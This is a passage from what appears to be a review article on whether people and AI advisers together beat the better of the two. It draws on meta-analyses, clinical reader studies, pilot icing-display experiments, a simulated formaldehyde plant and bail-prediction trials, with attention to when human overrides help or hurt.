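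| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Pair against the better of the two, when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| Pair against the better of the two, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| Pair against the better of the two, in decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Pair against the better of the two, in creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (not significant) |

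On average, then, people did better with AI advice than without it (augmentation), but the pair usually did worse than its better member would have done alone (no complementarity).

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the split. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. People did worse than the AI on the reviews, scoring 55 per cent, and the pair scored 69 per cent. People did better than the AI on the birds, scoring 81 per cent, and the pair scored 90 per cent.

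In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are therefore mostly about AI advisers and provide little evidence about systems where the machine decides.

Comparing the pair with its better member is also slightly biased against the pair. If a person and an AI would both score 80 per cent in the long run, luck will usually push the higher of their two measured scores above 80, so the pair has to beat an inflated standard. This bias is unlikely to explain a shortfall as large as 0.54.

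The AI systems in these experiments are now old. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, so pairs may have been catching up with their better member as the technology improved.

### Newer studies of generative AI

They don't seem to have caught up. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. This time AI agents searched for papers, decided which qualified and extracted the numbers. The run of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers.

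Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 54 of the experiments also measured the AI alone, and in those the pair did worse than its better member by 0.35. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the gap to 0.20, which was still statistically significant.

The agents may have made mistakes that nobody noticed, since people checked only 30 papers at each stage. More importantly, the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which can take a year or two to appear, so the AI systems it covers are often weaker than current ones. If the earlier pattern holds, stronger AI will be better alone on more tasks, and those are the tasks where giving people the final say reduces performance most.

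More encouragingly, the newer evidence shows that pairs came closer to complementarity when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments of this kind, with an average effect of +0.22 that could easily have been due to chance. The newer evidence is still only a correlation, because the studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways. But it suggests that a plant might gain more from having the AI forecast the temperature while the operator checks the instruments than from having both choose a setting and then reconcile their choices.

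### When a pair can win

A plant can't use an average over many tasks to predict whether its own operators and AI will do better together than the better of the two would alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive the exact conditions for this complementarity in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a scan shows a lesion or whether a valve has jammed.

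The person makes a judgement, the AI makes one, and the person then makes a final decision. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The last column below shows how often each pattern occurred when radiologists examined knee scans with AI support.

| Person's first judgement | AI's judgement | Final decision | Knee-scan decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 947 |
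| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |

Suppose the final decision never departs from a judgement that the person and the AI share. Campagner and colleagues prove that the pair then beats both of them exactly when two things are true:

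- When the person keeps her own view against the AI, she is right more often than wrong.
- When she gives up her own view for the AI's, the AI is right more often than wrong.

The pair's answer differs from the AI's only when the person disagrees with the AI and keeps her own answer. With only two possible answers, one of them must be right, so each of these cases gains or loses one correct decision compared with following the AI. The pair therefore does better than the AI if the person is right in most of these cases. Likewise, the pair's answer differs from the person's own only when she switches to the AI's, so the pair does better than she would alone if most of her switches are to the correct answer.

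The plant operator whose AI was right in 85 cases out of 100 did better with it than she would have done alone, but the pair did worse than the AI. She gained from switching to the AI's view in 9 disagreements, because the AI was right in 6 of them. She kept her own view in the other 16 and was right in only 7, which put the pair behind the AI.

If the AI does better alone than the person does, a pair that beats the AI also beats the person, so only the condition about the person keeping her own view needs checking.

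The theorem also helps to explain the split in the 2024 results. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* quotes Thomas Malone's suggestion that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing whom to trust. That may be true, but it isn't the whole explanation. Someone who is better than the AI is right in most of their disagreements, so she can outperform it just by sticking to her own view, whereas someone who is worse than the AI loses correct decisions by doing the same.

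### How much better her judgement has to be

As the AI improves, an operator needs much better reasons for insisting. Let *p* be the share of cases the operator gets right and *a* the share the AI gets right. If their errors are independent, the odds that she is the one who is right in a disagreement are

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*a*(1 − *p*)]

With *p* at 0.80 and *a* at 0.85, the odds are 0.12 to 0.17, so she is right in about 41 per cent of disagreements. A modest ability to tell her good hunches from her bad ones would make her overrides worthwhile. If *a* rises to 0.98, the odds fall to 0.016 to 0.196, and she is right in only one disagreement in 13.

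She should then insist only if she has evidence at least 12 times as likely to turn up when she is right as when the AI is right. A feeling of confidence will seldom be that informative, but a broken-leg case, such as seeing that a sensor's cable has come loose, might be.

These figures assume that all errors are equally serious and that she and the AI make errors independently. The second assumption gives her too much credit if both find the same cases hard.

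### The knee scans

In the knee study, 12 radiologists examined 120 MRI scans with a simulated AI, whose answers the researchers generated. The radiologists were right in 76 per cent of their first judgements and the AI in 80 per cent. After seeing the AI's answers, the radiologists were right in 77 per cent of their final decisions.

The people disagreed with the AI 507 times and kept their own view in 440 of those cases. They were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so overriding the AI led to 36 fewer correct decisions than always following it would have.

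Another 10 disappeared in a stranger way. In 12 cases the final decision went against a judgement that the radiologist and the AI had shared, and 11 of the 12 departures were mistakes. Campagner and colleagues have a more general theorem for data like these. The pair beats the AI if

right overrides − wrong overrides > shared right answers abandoned − shared wrong answers corrected

For the knee scans, the left side is 202 − 238 = −36 and the right side is 11 − 1 = 10, so the pair falls 46 correct decisions short of the AI. (The published counts add up to 1,548 decisions, although 12 radiologists and 120 scans should give 1,440, so the exact totals need some caution.)

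The radiologists had some sense of when to defer to the AI. It was right in 69 per cent of the disagreements where they switched to its answer, and in 54 per cent of those where they didn't. But they switched too rarely, only 67 times. If they had picked the right side in every disagreement and kept every shared answer, they would have been right 95 per cent of the time.

Campagner and colleagues blame failures like this on a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI leads people to rely on it too much and stop correcting its errors. The knee data don't fit that account well, because the radiologists kept their own view in 87 per cent of disagreements. They corrected 202 of the AI's errors but also rejected 238 of its correct answers.

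### Seven clinical studies

The knee scans are one of seven data sets in the paper. The last two columns of the table below, calculated from the published counts, show how often clinicians were right when they kept their own view and how often the AI was right when they switched to its answer.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Right when keeping own view | AI right when they switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
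| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% | 69% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% | 83% |
| Endoscopy, inflamed lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% | 75% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% | 55% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% | 60% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% | 88% |

Three of the seven pairs did better than either the clinician or the AI alone. In every study, clinicians gained from switching to the AI's answer. The other four pairs fell short because clinicians were wrong in most of the cases where they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer.

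The AI alone did better than the clinicians alone in all four studies where the pair failed to beat its better member. The clinicians alone did better, sometimes only slightly, in all three studies where the pair succeeded. The 2024 meta-analysis found the same split, but these seven studies are a small sample, all are clinical, and the task in the spine study used only 12 images.

Only the spine and colorectal studies used real AI, and both succeeded. That could be a coincidence, or it could be because researchers who simulate an AI also choose its mistakes, which may lack the patterns that an experienced user learns to recognise. If a real routing system always underestimates traffic after football matches, for example, drivers can learn to allow for it, but they couldn't do that with a simulated system that made random errors.

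All seven studies asked clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the AI's, and the order may itself affect the result.

### A stricter standard, and the case for averaging

Researchers disagree about what the pair should have to beat. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argues for comparing it, case by case, with whichever party did better on that case. A pair that only chooses between the two answers can match this standard by choosing the better answer every time, but can never beat it. For the operator with the 85-per-cent AI, the usual standard is 85 correct decisions out of 100, while Ferrario's is 95, the number of cases that the operator, the AI or both get right.

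That standard is too strict for deciding whether to install an AI adviser, because no plant can always choose correctly between the person's judgment and the AI's. It is useful for measuring how much performance the current arrangement loses by choosing wrongly.

Ferrario's analysis also shows why a pair has more scope to beat its better member when the answer is a quantity than when it is yes or no. Suppose a reactor needs a 5 per cent cut in its feed. If the operator proposes 8 per cent and the AI proposes 2, the average is exactly right. If they propose 8 and 6, the average is 7, which is worse than the AI's answer. Averaging helps most when the two err in opposite directions. Many control decisions are about quantities, such as how far to open a valve or how much power to reroute. For other decisions, averaging would be reckless. If the operator wants to steer left round an obstacle and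 the AI wants to steer right, the average course runs straight into the obstacle.

### Why people overrule reliable advice

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes how people can make decisions worse by correcting a machine that is more accurate than they are, as in baggage screening and face matching. It calls this *verschlimmbessern*, a German word for making something worse by trying to improve it. The article presents in plain language an explanation by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues, who published a paper on the problem in 2025.

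On this account, the most important reason is that people need to feel useful. Someone who is legally and morally responsible for a decision doesn't want to simply approve the AI's advice, even when that would give the best results. People also underestimate how accurate AI systems are, even after seeing the statistics, and may reject advice from a machine that they would have accepted from a colleague.

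Some experiments fit the explanation. In *The effect of known decision support reliability*, researchers told participants that a decision aid was 100, 90 or 80 per cent reliable, or told them nothing about its reliability. Only those who believed that it was always right followed it systematically. In the other three groups, the pair did worse than the aid alone. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people on a detection task and found that the more useful an aid became, the less efficiently they used it.

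Knowing that an aid sometimes fails is a poor reason to override it unless the operator also knows when it fails. Suppose an operator knows that 10 out of 100 recommendations are wrong, so she rejects 10 at random. On average she rejects one bad recommendation and nine good ones, which leaves her with 82 correct decisions instead of the 90 she would get by accepting every recommendation.

Ben Green and other critics of human oversight worry about the opposite behaviour, in which an overloaded official approves nearly everything. Both can happen, because people can reject good advice when they have time to form their own view and accept bad advice when they don't. Too little reliance also matters in safety-critical work. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) note that people commonly rely on alarm systems too little, and that accidents in highly technical fields often follow from inadequate responses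 to available alarms.

In-Mind's article doesn't conclude that people should be removed from decisions. Removing them would limit performance to what the AI achieves alone and give up the chance that the pair does better than either member. The argument for keeping people involved is weaker where the AI is far better than the person, because the pair has little left to gain and more to lose.

### Overrides at work

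People in experiments may not care much about the outcome. Field studies avoid that problem, although none of those below was done in a control room.

In *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) studied a pilot scheme at a city department that inspects restaurants. Inspectors ranked the restaurants they planned to visit. Two algorithms also ranked restaurants, one using past violations alone and the other using past violations and Yelp reviews. The department then gave inspectors lists that mixed restaurants from all three rankings in random order.

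In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, an early draft of the study, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) report that the restaurants the algorithms chose had over 50 per cent more violations than those the inspectors chose. But inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices. They visited 58 per cent of the restaurants that only they had put in the top 20, and 27 to 29 per cent of those that only one of the algorithms had put there.

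The inspectors probably didn't override the algorithms out of dislike for them, because the department hadn't mentioned algorithms, only that it had used data to choose the extra restaurants. The inspectors said they had tried to save travelling time, but one of the algorithms' restaurants was often closer than the one they visited next. They also didn't do significantly better at reaching overdue or more dangerous restaurants. The published study concludes that inspectors overrode the algorithms partly with the department's other aims in mind, but that doing so didn't improve outcomes. Nobody knows how clean the unvisited restaurants were, so the size of the missed opportunity is uncertain.

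In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants at a car-parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall when they overrode a data-driven tool. Their overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining products.

One plausible reason is that a newer product has a short sales history, so the tool has little to learn from and the merchant may know something that isn't in the data. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a study at another large retailer, supports this. Managers there improved forecasts by overriding the software when past data were scarce or conditions were uncertain, but made forecasts worse when they were under pressure from other people with an interest in the result. By analogy, plant operators'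 overrides might be more useful in the first weeks after a new reactor is fitted than in its tenth year of steady production, and less useful when they happen to protect a production target.

Individuals also differ. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of judges making bail decisions did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent did better.

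A plant that wants to let only its best operators override the AI needs a long record to identify them. An operator who was right in 12 of 20 overrides may be skilled, but someone with a 50% chance of being right each time would do at least that well in about one case out of four.

### Breast screening

The best evidence that AI support can help professionals in ordinary work comes from medicine. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which gives the final results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. The trial compared two ways of reading breast X-rays. In the standard method, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI assigned each scan to one radiologist or two and helped them detect cancers, as The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography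 Screening* explains.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. They caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for the standard method, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI.

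That is strong evidence of augmentation, but it can't establish complementarity because the trial had no group in which the AI read scans alone. We therefore don't know whether the radiologists and the AI together did better or worse than the AI would have done alone.

A smaller comparison comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial reviewed in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist with AI found 4 per cent more cancers, and the AI alone found 2 per cent fewer. The margins of error overlap, so the radiologist may have added little or nothing to the number of cancers the AI found. These figures also leave out false alarms.

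Results look very different for written diagnostic cases. In a trial Sánchez describes, doctors gained almost nothing from an adviser that was far better than they were. They scored 74 per cent without GPT-4, a language model that is now old, and 76 per cent with it, while the model scored 92 per cent on its own.

Part of the difference may come from how the work was divided. In the Swedish trial, the AI helped decide how much human attention each scan received, whereas the doctors with GPT-4 had to decide for themselves when and how to use it. A control room could copy the Swedish arrangement by having the AI choose which alarms need a second operator.

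### From separate cases to a running process

Ferrario and colleagues suggest treating complementarity as evidence that a particular way of combining people and AI is reliable for a particular task. Breast scans are separate cases, whereas each decision in a reactor changes the situation for the next, so on this view good results with scans are little evidence of reliability in a reactor.

Few studies come close to this. *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (2025) reports a simulation in which 100 people operated robots remotely and estimated how long the robots took to respond. The joint answer was either the person's or the AI's, whichever came with more confidence. This improved accuracy, but the size of the gain depended on how well the AI's confidence matched its reliability, and a poorly calibrated AI made the pair worse. The task was to estimate something about the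 controls, though, not to keep a process stable. In the wildfire game, where each choice affected the next, the pair did slightly better than the AI.

A simple model shows how a test on separate cases can rank two arrangements wrongly. Suppose 90 per cent of any temperature error in a reactor remains at the next step, and each new decision adds an error of its own:

next error = 0.9 × current error + new error

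One pair makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2 °C, while another is always 1 °C too hot. The second pair is twice as accurate on each decision, but in the running reactor its constant error builds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 °C. The first pair's random errors partly cancel and settle at a typical size of 2/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 4.6 °C.

An operator can be valuable here even if she chooses worse settings than the AI. If she notices the drift every five steps and resets the temperature, the constant error never gets beyond about 4.1 °C. Experiments that score each case separately can't measure this contribution, or the harm done by an operator whose repeated small corrections make a stable process swing back and forth.

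Averages also mislead when a few errors matter far more than the rest. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses judged how worried to be about intensive-care patients. Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, but 96 to 120 per cent worse when its predictions were most misleading. With misleading predictions, they misjudged cases that nurses without AI found easy. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State News) reports that they did so even when the screen also showed data that contradicted the prediction.

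A hypothetical plant shows how such results could affect costs. It makes 990 routine decisions a year and 10 dangerous ones. A mistake in a routine decision costs £1,000, and a mistake in a dangerous one costs £1 million.

| | Operator alone | Operator with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Routine mistakes | 100 | 40 |
| Dangerous mistakes | 1 | 3 |
| Decisions that were right | 89.9% | 95.7% |
| Cost of mistakes | £1.1 million | £3.04 million |

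The AI raises accuracy by almost six points and nearly triples the cost. Accuracy and cost can also both fall, if the operator spoils many routine decisions but stops the one that would have destroyed the plant. The nurse researchers therefore recommend testing people and AI together, and reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, does poorly and fails. With only 10 dangerous decisions a year, a plant would have to create most of those cases in a simulator.

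The AI alone may not be a fair comparison for control systems. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation can be the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. An air traffic organisation that can't let software direct aircraft by itself mainly wants to know whether its controllers do better with the software than without it.

But that reasoning becomes circular if the rule against letting the AI act alone depends on a belief that the pair is safer. Regulators can test that belief only by also measuring how the AI performs alone. For separate decisions, they could run the AI silently in the background and compare its choices with the controllers'. For a running process they would need a simulator, because each choice changes the situation in which the next one is made.

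## Does it matter who judges first and what the advice looks like?

An operator with the final say can receive advice in different ways. The AI might show her its recommendation before she has looked at the instruments, or only after she has recorded her own answer. It might report that a valve has jammed, or recommend that she open the bypass. It might advise her on every alarm or only on some. The 2024 meta-analysis found that human-AI pairs usually did worse than their better member, but it can't show which of these arrangements a control room should choose. A few experiments have compared them directly.

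### Road scenes under time pressure

Söffker and Shyshova report a road-traffic experiment in which people had a few seconds to recognise objects. In one arrangement, the AI marked the objects first and the person checked its marks. In the other, the person judged first, the AI analysed the same scene, and the person had to reconsider wherever the two results differed. Each arrangement produced 3,390 judgements.

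| How the final judgement came about | AI first | Person first |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI agreed, and were right | 2,213 | 1,666 |
| Person and AI agreed, and were wrong | 295 | 314 |
| Person's correction, right | 496 | 468 |
| Person's correction, wrong | 386 | 199 |
| AI's correction, right | – | 169 |
| AI's correction, wrong | – | 574 |
| **Share wrong** | **20%** | **32%** |

The whole difference comes from the AI's corrections. Without those 743 cases, people who judged first would have been wrong 19 per cent of the time, about the same as people who checked the AI's marks. Oddly, 77 per cent of the AI's corrections were wrong. The paper doesn't explain why, but perhaps the people and the AI disagreed mainly about objects that were hard to see.

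Another table in the same paper appears to swap the person-first and AI-first labels. It gives an error rate of 19.8 per cent for person-first and 30.1 per cent for AI-first, but the counts above and the results for each time limit both favour AI-first.

| Time limit | Person alone | AI first | Person first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20% | – | – |
| 6 seconds | 15% | 22% | 32% |
| 8 seconds | 15% | 19% | 28% |
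| 10 seconds | 38% | 18% | 30% |

With six or eight seconds, people did better alone than with the AI in either arrangement. The AI helped only at ten seconds, when people working alone did strangely badly. Söffker and Shyshova think too much time can make people less reliable, but harder scenes or different participants could produce the same pattern. They don't report how many people took part.

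The conclusion that the AI alone was the most reliable rests on an error of 11.3 per cent, which is 1 minus the mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors that combines results over many confidence thresholds. It isn't the share of judgements that were wrong, so it can't be compared with the other percentages. If each of the 496 right corrections repaired a wrong mark, the AI's own marks were wrong in at least 295 + 496 = 791 cases, or 23 per cent, compared with 20 per cent after people had checked them. In that case people slightly improved on the AI, and the experiment doesn't show a conflict between keeping a person in charge and getting the best decisions.

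### Should the person commit to an answer first?

Evidence from outside control systems supports having the person judge first instead. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break their bail terms. They did best when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. Noti and Chen add that other recent studies had similar results. Time pressure doesn't obviously explain the difference from the road scenes, where the AI-first arrangement led by 10 percentage points with six seconds and by 12 with ten. But even ten seconds is little time to form a view and then reconsider it, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

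Judging first has a drawback even without a time limit, because people tend to stick to their first answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. People who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

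Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI judge separately. If they agree, that is the decision. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's advice either, breaks the tie. People still make up the majority, but nobody has to weigh the AI's advice.

In 100 typical cases from their data, the AI is right and the person wrong in 21, and the reverse is true in 13. With the AI as adviser, the person ends up right in about 7 of the 21 and 10 of the 13. With a tiebreaker, the final decision is right in about 15 of the 21 and 6 of the 13. The tiebreaker arrangement therefore corrects fewer of the AI's mistakes but keeps more of its correct answers, and gets between three and four more decisions right overall. Across all the data, its average advantage was 4.45 percentage points, and it did better in all ten sets.

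If everyone's errors are independent and both people are equally good, the accuracy of this arrangement is

*p*² + 2*ap*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of cases each person gets right and *a* is the AI's share. With operators at 80 per cent and an AI at 85 per cent, the three together reach 91 per cent. With an AI at 98 per cent they reach only 95, so the AI would do better alone. The crossover comes at *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), which is 94 per cent for these operators. Two mediocre judges can outvote an excellent one.

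The arrangement also requires a second person to be available, in these data for between 22 and 49 per cent of cases. A grid company planning for the next day could arrange that, but a driver can't. When the AI is wrong, the arrangement also does worse than ordinary advice, by about 12 percentage points. If a plant's AI rarely fails but its failures are dangerous, a gain in average accuracy may not make up for this.

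### Following the more confident answer

A fixed rule can also settle disagreements without a second person. One such rule is to take whichever answer came with more confidence, as in the robot experiment in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*. Each participant judged 100 times which of two robots responded with less delay. The software adjusted the difficulty to keep people about 70 per cent accurate, and the researchers set the simulated AI's accuracy to 70 per cent too. Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 4, then saw the AI's answer and confidence and could change their minds.

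Among the 80 people whose results the researchers analysed, the rule did better than letting the person choose after seeing the advice.

The rule's accuracy depends partly on how well the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one, so a score of 0.5 would mean the confidence ratings were useless. They call this calibration, though that word usually means that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. One version of the AI took its confidence ratings from earlier participants who scored at least 0.65, and the other from participants who scored 0.55 or less. Both versions were right equally often, but the rule reached 75 per cent accuracy with the first and 70 per cent with the second.

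The AI's calibration also affected the people who made the final choice themselves. They made nearly four helpful changes of mind for each harmful one with the better-calibrated AI, but about as many harmful changes as helpful ones with the other AI.

In a further comparison, which matched the poorly calibrated AI with data from all the participants, the rule did slightly worse than the better of the two parties alone. The paper reports this difference as highly significant, but the test statistic it gives, 1.15, would normally be well within the range of chance. The results clearly show that good confidence ratings make the rule more useful, but they are much weaker evidence that bad ratings make it harmful.

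### Describing the problem or prescribing the action

The advice discussed so far has been an answer to a question. In control systems it can also be an instruction, and that may change how people respond when it is wrong.

Ice on an aircraft's wing or tail can cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. A pilot usually pushes the nose down after a wing stall and pulls back after a tail stall. Pilots often can't see the tail, so an adviser that identifies where the ice is could be very useful. It could show the ice's location (a "status display") or the response (a "command display").

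Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested status and command displays with 27 pilots. Nine pilots had the status display, nine had the command display and nine had neither. Each flew 20 approaches in a simulator that moved like an iced aircraft. Eight approaches involved wing ice, eight involved tail ice and four had no ice. The displays were right 70 per cent of the time.

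Pilots did better with either display than without one when its information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that pilots stalled 30 per cent of the time without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. These rates apparently combine the two displays.

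An aid that is right 70 per cent of the time would therefore lead to stalls in

0.70 × 18 + 0.30 × 89 = 39 per cent

of encounters, which is worse than having no aid. It would have to be right more than 83 per cent of the time to break even, assuming that pilots responded in the same way to a more reliable aid. They might well trust it more, in which case its remaining errors would do even more damage.

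Wrong information did the most harm with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. The command display probably did worse because it tells pilots what to do. A pilot who reads "tail ice" on a status display still has to work out the response, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should with tail ice. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

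Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, are less categorical. They think a command may be better in an emergency such as a stall, where any delay is dangerous, and a status display may be better when there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious. Their view of emergencies fits the take-off experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, in which "Go" and "Abort" worked better than a caution message, and TCAS, which issues its resolution advisories as commands. But in an icing stall, both a delay and a wrong response can be dangerous, so the two parts of the advice sometimes conflict.

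A later experiment, reported in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), kept the icing task but varied what pilots knew about the aid. Thirty instructor pilots flew 28 approaches each. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The second group stalled significantly less often and was more likely to reverse an initial response that wasn't working.

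Confidence displays don't always help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people used an automated aid more accurately when they could see how it worked, but not when they could see how confident it was. People interpret probabilities poorly, so low confidence may not prompt them to check the advice, as it should in theory. The pilots may have had an advantage because they could soon tell from the aircraft itself whether they had responded correctly.

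Nine pilots per group is a small sample from which to draw a general rule about displays, and other evidence is limited. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of a collision-avoidance adviser for ships, most earlier research on reliability, task difficulty and transparency used aids that only diagnose problems.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tests an alternative for pilots, in which the system supports them continuously as a situation develops. This is meant to help them reason forward from the situation, whereas a bare recommendation leads them to reason backward from the AI's answer. Pilots thought more about matters the system didn't cover, and decided faster when they also had recommendations. The approach suits emergencies that build up slowly, but can't do much for one that begins and ends within half a minute.

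### A simulated formaldehyde plant

Experiments with a running process are rarer. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, put 92 people in charge of a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. They worked in four groups, each with one more kind of support than the last:

1. ordinary alarms and paper procedures
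2. alarms filtered by priority
3. procedures on the screen
4. an AI adviser

The adviser detected a fault early, described its likely consequences and listed the recovery steps, shortened to fit the situation. It was therefore both a status display and a command display.

Every group faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed. In the second, the tank's nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. In the third, which was harder, the cooling system developed a fault that only a colleague out in the plant could repair. For 18 minutes, the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating while alarms flooded in.

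Amazu and colleagues analysed results from 87 people. In the first two scenarios, operators with the adviser reacted and restored the pressure sooner, and had fewer alarms to deal with, than operators who had only the filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. In the second scenario, they also set the controls more accurately and had better outcomes. In the third, the adviser made almost no difference. Operators with the adviser acknowledged more alarms but didn't prevent overheating significantly more often.

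Replacing ordinary alarms with filtered ones, a much simpler change, did seem to help in the alarm flood. Operators with filtered alarms kept the reactor under control for longer and failed less often, though they set the cooling less accurately. An operator facing dozens of alarms may benefit more from a shorter list than from another message on the screen.

That contrast needs some caution because Amazu and colleagues made nearly 100 comparisons, and about five would look significant by chance even if no kind of support had any effect. The lower failure rate with filtered alarms is a modest result that could be one of these, but the faster reactions with the AI adviser are far too strong a result to put down to chance. With 21 people in each of the last two groups, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate benefit from the adviser in the third scenario.

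The effect on workload is harder to judge. In the first scenario, people with the adviser silenced fewer alarms and opened fewer procedures, so they had less to do. But someone with less to do can still be under more strain, for example from deciding whether to believe the adviser.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

Checking advice takes effort even when the advice is good. Noti and Chen therefore trained a separate model to determine when an algorithm should give advice. In their experiment, 1,096 people recruited online predicted the risk that defendants would break their bail terms. Each person made a prediction first, and the model then showed them the algorithm's prediction only if it was likely to be more accurate than theirs.

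The model, trained on 6,250 earlier predictions, made the right choice 74 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for always giving advice. The score in the table is 1 minus the average squared error, so a perfect score is 1.

| When people saw the algorithm's prediction | Score | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
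| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |
| Algorithm alone | 0.801 | – |

Selective advice did better than constant advice, but random advice didn't, so the benefit came from choosing the right moments to give it. The last arrangement involving people isn't achievable in practice because it requires knowing the answers in advance, but it shows how much a better model could improve results. On a second measure, which weights errors by size, people with selective advice did better than the algorithm alone.

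The average does not show that one type of error fell while the other rose, which would matter in a plant. Compared with constant advice, selective advice cut the share of harmless defendants whom people rated as high risk from 38 to 23 per cent, but it raised the share of violators whom they rated as low risk from 42 to 51 per cent. An alarm adviser with the same pattern would make operators calmer but cause them to miss more real faults. Its designers would have to train it to treat a missed fault as worse than a false alarm.

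People may also be more likely to follow advice when they get it less often. Among people who received advice at random, those who happened to get less of it were somewhat more likely to follow it. When people always received advice, their own first predictions came to resemble the algorithm's. Unaided people predicted zero risk in about one case in ten, and these predictions were unusually accurate. The algorithm never predicted zero risk, and people who always saw its predictions almost stopped predicting it too. So asking a person to judge first doesn't keep her judgement independent if she sees the AI's answer every time.

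A newer experiment suggests that people's response to rare advice depends on how expert they consider themselves. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised on all of them or only on some. The AI withheld advice at random, and its advice was equally good in both groups. People who considered themselves expert accepted more of the advice when it was selective, while others tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues' explanation is that confident people have to reconcile each recommendation with their own opinion, so fewer recommendations take them less effort, while less confident people lose help they were counting on.

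Experienced control-room operators presumably resemble the first group, which is encouraging, but a trainee on the night shift may not. Selective advice also works best when the person has time to answer first. An operator with ten minutes to decide has enough time, unlike a driver approaching an exit.

### Which effects recur

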